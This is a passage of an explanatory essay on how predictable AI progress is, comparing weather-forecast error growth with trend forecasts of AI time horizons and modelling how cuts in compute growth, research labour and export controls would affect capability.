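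Variation in compute explains 73% to 94% of the variation in NOAA's errors, but that is weak evidence of cause. Satellites and methods improved over the same decades, so they would also correlate with the falling error. Thompson and colleagues reply that weather agencies test extra compute before buying it, and that these tests show real gains. Staff growth can't explain the trend, since NOAA's workforce shrank from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. The estimate of a third of a degree probably still overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gain came from the better methods that arrived with each new machine.

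Large increases in compute improve forecasts only a little because adding detail takes so much of it. A physics-based forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes about eight times the compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leader in the field, went from boxes 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. At eight times per halving, that change alone multiplied the compute needed by nearly 13,000. Forecasters also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results spread, which can multiply the compute by another 50 to 100.

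Better use of data also improved forecasts. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) estimates how much each source contributed to 30 years of progress by comparing ECMWF's operational forecasts with a second set in which only the number of observations changed. Most of the reduction in error came from better forecasting models. Better estimates of the starting state made a large contribution around 2000, and the extra observations contributed less. The comparison begins after satellites were in use and covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics, so it is weak evidence about the value of the first satellites.

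Around 2000, weather forecasters learned to use data they already had. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere had been clearly worse than those for the northern, but the two became almost equal after 1999. Bauer and colleagues attribute this improvement to a technique that searches for the starting state that best fits satellite and other observations over several hours. The technique took more than ten years to develop.

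Measured progress can also stall for years without forecasts having reached a limit. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) reported that ECMWF's main skill score had hardly changed in more than three years, although every upgrade in that time had improved forecasts in advance tests. The atmosphere is easier to predict in some periods than in others, which can hide a real improvement.

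### Errors that double

Small mistakes about today's weather grow, and this limits what better data can achieve. Suppose the starting error is $E_0$ and errors double every $d$ days. After $t$ days the error is

$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

If a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches $E_{\max}$, the useful lead time is

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E_{\max}}{E_0}.$$

Halving the starting error adds one doubling time, $d$ days, to the forecast range $T$, however good the forecast already was. A tenfold cut adds $3.3d$ and a thousandfold cut about $10d$. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, give a doubling time of about one day for errors as large as those in today's starting data. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would add about ten days. If all the progress since 1980 had come from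 better starting data, a gain of one day per decade would mean that the starting error halved every ten years.

Faults in the forecasting model make the return smaller still, because they add new error throughout the forecast. If they add $s$ per day, the error grows at the rate $aE + s$, where $a = \ln 2 / d$, and the useful lead time becomes

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E_{\max} + s/a}{E_0 + s/a}.$$

The forecasting model's faults have the same effect as an extra starting error of $s/a$ that no observation can remove. Suppose $s/a$ is as large as $E_0$ and $d$ is one day. Halving the starting error then cuts the denominator from 2 units to 1.5 and adds only 0.4 days to the forecast range. Even a perfect starting state would add just one day. Any further gain requires a better forecasting model, which fits Källén and Magnusson's finding that model improvements contributed most.

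It is hard to tell whether the error in a particular forecast came from the starting state or the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast past weather, and adjusted either the starting state or the model's parameters until the forecast matched the record as closely as possible. The two adjustments reduced the error by similar amounts, and so did many mixtures of them. Forecasters who split AI progress between compute and software have the same difficulty, because many different splits fit the past equally well.

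Vonich and Hakim ran the optimisation again, accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved the forecasts of Pangu-Weather, another AI system. The gap between the two systems' average gains from the new starting state narrowed from 64% to 10%. A correction that works in both systems is more likely to fix errors in the weather data than to compensate for one system's faults.

Compute requirements also multiply in fields outside weather forecasting. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million, so each extra turn takes ten times the compute. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and with a similar gain in Go. In these cases, steady progress needs exponential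 growth in resources, and it slows when that growth slows.

### The butterfly effect

The doubling time is constant only for fairly large errors. Selz and Craig describe how very small errors grow much faster. These errors start in storms and other places where moist air rises, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two simulations that began nearly identical no longer resemble each other. Waves and outflowing air carry the differences to larger scales. After about two weeks, even planet-sized weather patterns differ.

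Smaller starting errors grow faster, so each halving of the error adds less lead time than the one before. If the first halving added a day and each later one added half as much as the last, endless halvings would add only two days in total. Better measurement could then never extend the forecast past a fixed limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz identified this limit in 1969, and it later became known as the butterfly effect.

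Selz and Craig looked for the limit of weather forecasting by starting simulations with ten sizes of error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and recording how long each set took to diverge by a fixed amount. In a conventional physics-based model, lead time rose steadily until the starting error was about a tenth of today's. After that the gains shrank, and lead time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact limit depends on how much error a user will accept. Cutting the starting error tenfold would add about 3.3 days of lead time if errors double at their ordinary rate. At one day per decade, that improvement would take more than thirty years.

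None of the six AI weather systems that Selz and Craig tested reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, smaller starting errors kept adding lead time at the same rate, as though there were no limit to how far ahead they could forecast. GraphCast's lead time did level off, at 15 to 17 days, but the cause was numerical noise in its calculations. Two other systems showed rapid early error growth on graphics chips but not on ordinary processors.

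Larger systems did no better, including Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, and learned from a much wider mixture of data. Selz and Craig think the cause is the training data, which are estimates of past weather with errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny errors in the test. A system trained on them can't learn how tiny errors grow, however much of the same data it receives. This doesn't seem to harm ordinary forecasts, which start with large errors, but it means a forecasting model can be excellent at the lead times people test and still be badly wrong about how far ahead forecasts can go.

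Some researchers think the limit may be further away. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes GraphCast runs that stayed skilful for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit, after their starting state was optimised using the weather that followed. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The results suggest that a starting state exists from which GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for a month.

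Vonich and Hakim report that the optimised starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 start dates, but cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, on the fourth day. Much of GraphCast's improvement therefore probably came from offsetting its own faults, and it is one of the systems that misrepresent how small errors grow. The smaller gain in Pangu-Weather suggests that estimates of the starting state can still improve, but it is little evidence against a two-week limit.

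### A new method trained on old data

AI weather systems are also the best evidence that forecast skill can rise quickly. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI system had errors 5% to 15% lower than its physics-based system for most variables, at lead times of up to 15 days. For precipitation, the AI system gained up to one day of lead time over the physics-based system, about as much as a decade of ordinary progress. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better, although it tended to underestimate their strength. The AI system became fully operational on 25 February 2025, less than two years after Pangu-Weather became the first AI system to slightly outperform ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

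Pangu-Weather achieved the improvement by learning from 39 years of existing data, without a new network of satellites or a larger computer for each forecast. In Selz and Craig's first test (2023), also titled *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, each experiment with Pangu-Weather took 16 core-hours of computing. The same experiment took 2,900 core-hours with a physics-based forecasting model of similar detail and 1.3 million with a very detailed one. These figures exclude the one-time compute used to train Pangu-Weather.

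But the new method still depended on decades of work with the old one. Its training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based forecasting model. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AI weather systems mostly depend on ERA5 and on ECMWF's daily estimates of the current weather for both training and forecasting. If the physics-based system stopped, most AI weather systems would lose the estimates their forecasts start from.

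People who forecast AI progress have no comparable dataset. Thirty-nine years of global weather maps, at one every six hours, provide about 57,000 examples, while only seven AI systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. A learning method as good as Pangu-Weather would have almost nothing to learn from, and researchers can't lengthen the historical record by spending more.

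### How predictable is technology?

No known equations govern technological progress, so forecasters usually extend a trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well that would have worked for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and milk. Each backtest calculated the average rate of change from six years of costs and extended it by up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total.

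Their forecasting model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount $\mu$ plus a random shock, whose typical size is $K$. Shocks are permanent, so a factory fire or a lucky invention affects every later cost. If $\hat\mu$ is the forecaster's estimate of $\mu$, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead misses by

$$\tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \text{the sum of } \tau \text{ future shocks}.$$

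The forecaster averages $m$ past yearly changes to estimate $\mu$, so the variance of the estimate is $K^2/m$. An error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so the forecast multiplies it by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. The future shocks are independent of one another and add $\tau K^2$. Together they give an error variance of

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

More data shrinks only the second term. The table shows the typical error, the square root of the variance, in units of $K$.

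| Lead time | 5 years of data | 20 years of data | Unlimited data | Gain from 5 to 20 years | Gain from 5 years to unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 years | 2.19 | 1.86 | 1.73 | 15% | 21% |
| 10 years | 5.48 | 3.87 | 3.16 | 29% | 42% |

For forecasts three years ahead, four times as much data cuts the typical error by 15%, and perfect knowledge of the past trend cuts it by 21%. The benefit is larger further ahead because the error from a wrong growth rate builds up over time.

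Data help more with estimating how wrong a forecast might be. A forecaster has to estimate the noise $K$ as well as $\mu$, and a short record can make progress look smoother than it is. Farmer and Lafond account for this by multiplying the squared error, measured relative to the estimated noise, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. That factor is 2 with five years of data and 1.12 with twenty. Misestimating $K$ doesn't make the forecasts themselves less accurate, but with a short record, error bars without this correction will be much too narrow.

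The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because shocks tend to come in runs, and a year of fast progress is often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predictions matched the record well at nearly all lead times. With their estimate of how strongly successive shocks are related, the two gains from extra data at three years fall slightly, from 15% and 21% to about 13.5% and 19%.

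Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper a year and had a typical shock of about 15%. DNA sequencing improved more than eight times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and its shocks were five to six times as large. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that riskier investments may bring higher returns. AI capability is rising much faster than any of their technologies improved, so its shocks could be larger too, although costs and capability scores aren't directly comparable.

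Information about inputs may improve forecasts less than one would hope. Wright's law predicts cost from total production instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from a time trend. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasts based on compute may likewise make the same errors as forecasts based on dates, as long as compute keeps growing steadily.

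### Applying the formula to AI

Nobody has a good estimate of $K$ for the time horizon, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the horizon's typical yearly shock is one doubling, about half as large as the 207-day trend line's miss after a year. The typical error three years ahead is then 2.2 doublings (a factor of about 4.6) with five years of data, and 1.7 doublings (a factor of 3.3) with unlimited data.

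We can also use the formula to calculate the gain in lead time, as with weather forecasts. If a user can accept a typical error of two doublings, five years of data allow forecasts 2.6 years ahead. Collecting data for another fifteen years extends this to only 3.4 years, and even unlimited data would extend it to only four.

A change in the growth rate can matter far more than either term in the formula. METR's refit in January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024 and 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Ten doublings, enough to turn a 12-hour horizon into about six working years, would take 2.4 years at the faster rate and 5.4 years at the slower one. Three years ahead, the two forecasts differ by 6.7 doublings (a factor of about 100), three times the typical error of 2.2 doublings.

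The formula gives no basis for choosing between the two rates, because it assumes $\mu$ never changes. That assumption worked fairly well for Farmer and Lafond's technologies. Forecast errors kept falling as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test, which is what stable growth rates would produce. With AI, the longer history gave the slower rate, and forecasts based on it were too low. Farmer and Lafond note that when the rate changes over time, squared errors can grow even faster than the square of the lead time.

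### Which errors can resources reduce?

A larger budget can reduce forecasting errors that come from not knowing enough about the past and present, but it can't remove errors caused by events that haven't happened yet. The table sorts the main causes of error in AI forecasts.

| Cause of error | Can more resources reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Chance in test results | Yes, with more tasks and more attempts per system |
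| Faults shared by every result from one test programme | Yes, but only with a separate programme |
| Systems and budgets that companies keep private | Yes, if companies grant access |
| Too short a record | Partly, by testing more old systems on current tests |
| Changes in investment | Partly, when companies have already committed the money |
| Methods that nobody has invented | No |
| Future laws, bans and pauses | Mostly no |

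Some causes move between the two groups over time. The training method behind reasoning systems was unpredictable in detail before anyone had made it work. Once a company was using it, outsiders lacked only information, and access to the company could have given them a few months' warning. Likewise, a forecaster could learn today about a chip order that a company has already placed, but not whether the company will decide to order more in three years.

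More tests bring sharply diminishing returns because they reduce the error from chance in the test results but not the error from future events. If each source causes a typical error of one doubling, the total error is about 1.41 doublings. A hundred times as many tests reduce the total to 1.005 doublings, and the next hundredfold increase reduces it by only about another half a per cent. Returns also diminish sharply when the results of one test programme share the same faults.

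Using extra compute for simulations has the same problem. A million runs of a forecasting model show what its assumptions imply more precisely than a thousand runs do, but if one assumption is wrong, both sets of runs give the wrong date.

### Can anyone forecast discoveries?

Much of the irreducible error comes from discoveries, which nobody can forecast, according to an old argument. To predict exactly what researchers will discover in 2028, a forecaster would have to describe the discovery, and anyone who could describe it in enough detail would already have made it. Progress in AI depends on discoveries, so if this argument is right, its course is unpredictable in principle, however much data or compute forecasters have.

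Farmer and Lafond concede at the start of their paper that forecasting innovation might seem a contradiction in terms, but they argue that a forecaster needs to know only the combined effect of future discoveries, not what they will be. Similarly, an insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but can estimate the number well. Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs without considering the particular inventions and setbacks behind each technology, and their predicted error ranges held up.

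The reply depends on discoveries being numerous and individually small. If useful ideas arrive at random, at an average of 20 a year, a forecaster should expect 60 over three years, and the actual number will typically be within about 13% of that. If progress instead depends on one large breakthrough every five years on average, the chance of none in the next three years is about 55%, of exactly one 33%, and of two or more 12%. The forecaster knows the average rate equally well in both cases, but it is much less useful for predicting progress in the second.

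The evidence about AI is mixed. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain, which resembles the second case. But capability has risen quite steadily across several such changes, perhaps because developers combine new methods gradually and because compute growth smooths the trend.

Farmer and Lafond's test also makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of the period couldn't have known which ones to drop. The test is good evidence about technologies that keep improving, but it isn't good evidence of how often a technology that is improving now will stop.

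AI forecasters can therefore reasonably predict an average rate of progress and a range around it. They have much less basis for predicting the date of a particular breakthrough or for assuming the next will be as large as the last.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

Errors in weather forecasts are known to grow exponentially, but nobody has shown that AI progress is chaotic in this way. In Farmer and Lafond's forecasting model, the error, measured in doublings, grows with the square root of the lead time at first and in proportion to it later, rather than exponentially. Weather forecasts also have a two-week limit beyond which they are useless, and no such limit is known for forecasts of AI.

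Mistakes about the present therefore matter less than in weather forecasting, where they grow until they ruin the forecast. If METR's estimate of the best current time horizon is half the true value, a trend forecast will be one doubling too low both next year and in five years. At 89 days per doubling, every date in the forecast will be about three months late.

This could change if AI systems do more of the research themselves. A company with a slightly better system would then do research slightly faster, which would improve its system further. A small gap between two companies could widen at a growing rate and come to matter a great deal, as small differences do in the weather. No one has enough data to test whether this is happening.

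Meteorologists also have advantages that AI forecasters lack. The laws of physics don't change, and each day's weather tests the forecasting model across the whole globe. An ECMWF researcher who improves the one-day wind forecast can check the result the next day, but someone who improves a three-year AI forecast has to wait three years for one result, and the methods for building AI systems may have changed by then.

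AI forecasts also differ from weather forecasts in that they can change the outcome, because they reach the people who decide how fast AI develops. If a company's directors believe a forecast that AI systems will soon do most programming, they may order more chips, and the event may arrive sooner. A government that believes the same forecast may restrict large training runs and delay the event. A forecast can then fail because people believed it, and spending more on the forecast may make this more likely, since a more convincing forecast has more influence.

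When governments act on forecasts, the record becomes harder to learn from. Suppose forecasters predict a dangerous capability for 2028, a government responds with new rules, and the capability doesn't appear. The forecast scores badly, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the rules. A meteorologist who predicts rain on a dry day knows the forecast was wrong, but an AI forecaster can't be sure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing.

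## What would happen to AI capability if compute growth were cut?

A government considering a limit on compute needs to compare what would happen with and without it. Compute growth could also slow without any law, if chips, power or money run short. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

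A trend line based only on time can't show how a cut in compute growth would affect AI capability. METR's trend line predicts time horizons from release dates alone, so its forecast for 2030 is the same whether compute grows fourfold a year or not at all. The line fitted past data because compute, staff and budgets were all growing, and a cut would break that pattern.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. People respond to the rules they face, so a pattern in past data can disappear when the rules change. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the United States stores gold, so the record shows no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. Someone who relied on that record might dismiss the guards, which would give thieves a reason to try.

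Lucas's remedy was to model the causes behind a pattern. For AI, that means working out how compute produces capability and how developers would behave if they had less compute.

### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecasting model of this kind. They start by assuming that the time horizon $h$ depends only on effective compute, which is training compute $T$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$. If $g$ stands for a yearly growth rate, in logarithms, then

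$$g_h = \gamma\,(g_T + g_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Next they need to know where better algorithms come from. They assume that companies find them by running experiments, and that experimental compute $E$ is the only input that limits the search:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at the rate $\theta E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

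$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at the rate $g$, putting the two results together gives

$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

The time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that $\gamma$ is constant too. If so, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth.

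The formula reproduces the past reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and take 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from earlier work on OpenAI, so the multiplier in front of $g$ is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice a year, and the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or once every 206 days. METR's original figure was 207 days, though the inputs are too rough to expect such a close match. If the growth rate were halved, compute would double once a year instead of twice, and the horizon would double about every 412 days.

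If compute stopped growing entirely, including the compute used for experiments, companies would keep finding better algorithms, but more slowly each year. If $\beta$ is 1, the horizon's growth would fall from 1.8 doublings a year to 0.9 immediately, 0.4 after one year and less than 0.2 after three.

A law might instead limit the size of training runs but not experiments. With the same numbers, if training compute stopped growing but experimental compute kept growing, the horizon would grow at about 49% of its old rate. That estimate is probably too high if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs.

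### Testing the formula on Llama and Qwen

If $\gamma$ is constant, systems trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should also be the same for families that use different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. They tested the Llama systems on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

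They then fitted one slope to all the points, but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation ($R^2$ = 0.906). The trend flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 systems on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest one. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each system's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, which raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

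This supports the link between effective compute and the horizon. But Meta and Alibaba held their algorithms fixed within each model family, so the test can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow if experimental compute grew more slowly. Nearly half of the predicted slowdown depends on the assumption that it would, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable.

### How long the delays would be

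The forecast combines the formula with OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute would grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend line implies.

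Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. Suppose capability growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that the original trend places at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one that it places at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. The 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go to reach a given length and is delayed more.

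The delays would be longer if extra compute improves capability less as systems grow. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this to the Llama and Qwen data, and it fit slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972. Under that curve, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

Newer systems have already passed the starting point of these forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 3.8 doublings, or until about April 2028 even at METR's original pace. OpenAI's projected slowdown would hardly have begun by then, so the predicted four-year delay for that milestone would mostly disappear, though later milestones would still come late.

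The same results fit the formula poorly. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, more than twice as fast as before. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, compute would have had to grow nearly twentyfold a year. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Experimental compute may have grown faster, and the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. But Whitfill and colleagues warned that their formula would hold only until AI systems did enough of the research to speed it up, and AI may already be doing so.

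### Can research labour replace compute?

An appendix to the forecast also accounts for human researchers. It gives labour two-thirds of the weight in the search for algorithms and compute one-third, and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows slowly and training compute still has its full effect. If research labour grew tenfold a year, which would be possible only with AI researchers, and compute grew fourfold, the reduction would be only about 28% under the same formula.

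Those results assume that labour can replace compute to a fixed, moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is high, a company that is short of compute can make up for it with more careful thought about which experiments to run. When $\sigma$ is near zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A standard formula for research output $R$ is

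$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $K$ is research compute and $L$ is research labour. Equal weights are chosen here for simplicity. If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, output starts at 1 as well. The table shows what happens if a company then gets far more labour, for example from AI systems, and no more compute. The last column shows how much labour it would need to keep output at 1 after losing half its compute.

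| $\sigma$ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Labour needed to offset half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 1.6× |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 2× |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no amount is enough |

With 1,000 times as much labour, output is 330 times higher in the top row and unchanged in the bottom one. The values of $\sigma$ in those two rows both come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. The estimate of 2.58 is based on how far the companies moved from staff to compute in response, which indicates how easily one replaces the other.

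Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading systems. As those systems grow, each such experiment takes more compute and costs more, even though each operation is cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as experiments became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. Under this assumption the estimate was −0.10, a negative value that makes no sense in the theory but is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

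The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was several times its training compute. Whitfill and Wu say that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments.

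### A speed-up from software alone

If labour can replace compute, cutting compute growth might have little effect on capability once AI systems are good researchers. They would find better algorithms, which would improve the next systems without new chips. Whitfill and Wu show that with $\sigma$ below 1, this loop would accelerate only if each improvement made the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have produced the acceleration, which they think is implausible. With $\sigma$ above 1, acceleration is possible if the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

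Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) estimated how strongly AI progress now speeds up AI research. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on the ECI. For progress to sustain itself, those points have to raise research effort by about the same factor, or around 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from a system 16 points above the one available when the company launched its coding tool, which is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably further below the threshold. They also think the return is rising, and METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

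The case for a hard limit rests on the formula $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is compute and research raises $A$. Capability can then never exceed $T^2$, so without more compute, even fully automating research would produce only one jump up to that ceiling. One reply, a version of the Lucas critique, is that developers under a lasting cap would look for algorithms that need less compute. Historical data can't show how many they would find.

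Some direct evidence suggests that returns to AI labour fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI systems tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The systems found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. However, one small task is weak evidence for a general rule, and newer systems may get further before levelling off.

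Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a software-only speed-up is plausible. He holds compute and human staff fixed, and finds that two things have to happen fast enough. AI systems have to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. They also have to need less compute to run, because a fixed stock of chips could otherwise support only a fixed number of them.

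Tadepalli measures each condition by how many doublings of progress come from one doubling of cumulative research effort, and the condition holds if that number exceeds 1. His central estimate for the takeover of tasks is 3.45, based mainly on growth in METR's time horizon. His estimate for running costs is only 1.07, which he gets by dividing annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithms. Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 simulations he ran with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. He warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most: none of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced a self-sustaining speed-up, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

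These simulations can't settle the argument about experiments, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He acknowledges that a shortage of experimental or training compute could prevent a speed-up that his calculation allows. As a rough adjustment, suppose experiments supply a third of research effort, the weight in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, and experimental compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips. Past research effort then grew faster than staff numbers did, so the estimate of 1.07 falls to about 0.95. If experimental compute is frozen, only the other two-thirds of research effort can grow, which reduces the figure to about 0.64. Progress would slow down at that value, but the range around Tadepalli's estimate is wide enough that it could still speed up.

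### Which discoveries needed large compute?

Past research is another guide to how much a cap would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much compute the experiments behind each one took. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of them needed a lot of hardware to test.

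Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic improvements he studied would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2. A cap of eight H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used to develop new improvements, excluding those that needed almost none, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap near that level could limit progress.

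His count leaves out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and later work to check that a method still helps at scale. It also leaves out everything closed companies discovered and everything after pretraining. These gaps make caps look less harmful to research than they would be. However, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully, running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones early, which would reduce the harm.

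Counting improvements also gives a minor one the same weight as the Transformer or the Chinchilla rule, which accounted for most of the efficiency gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. The Transformer took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit comes at large scale. The final test of the Chinchilla rule was a training run far larger than GPT-2's. A compute cap could therefore allow many discoveries but remove much of their value.

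*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments on small language models at two sizes, trained with and without particular improvements. The improvements that help at every scale together cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of up to 3.5. The improvements that depend on large scale made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline.

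### Export controls as a test

The closest real example of a compute cut is the American rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to argue that such controls can't stop progress completely. DeepSeek reported training the model in 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a weaker version of the H100. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. DeepSeek used about one-eleventh of the chip time by using better methods.

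Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which covers training but not the experiments beforehand. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests that the company would have done more with better access. One strong system can't show how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls. The controls also didn't freeze compute, since DeepSeek still had a large number of H800s.

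A proper test needs a forecast that later results could contradict. Sanderson and colleagues claim that controls can't completely prevent near-frontier systems, which is true if even one Chinese company builds one. Barnett predicted in 2025 that controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, but he gave no rate or date, so nobody can score the prediction.

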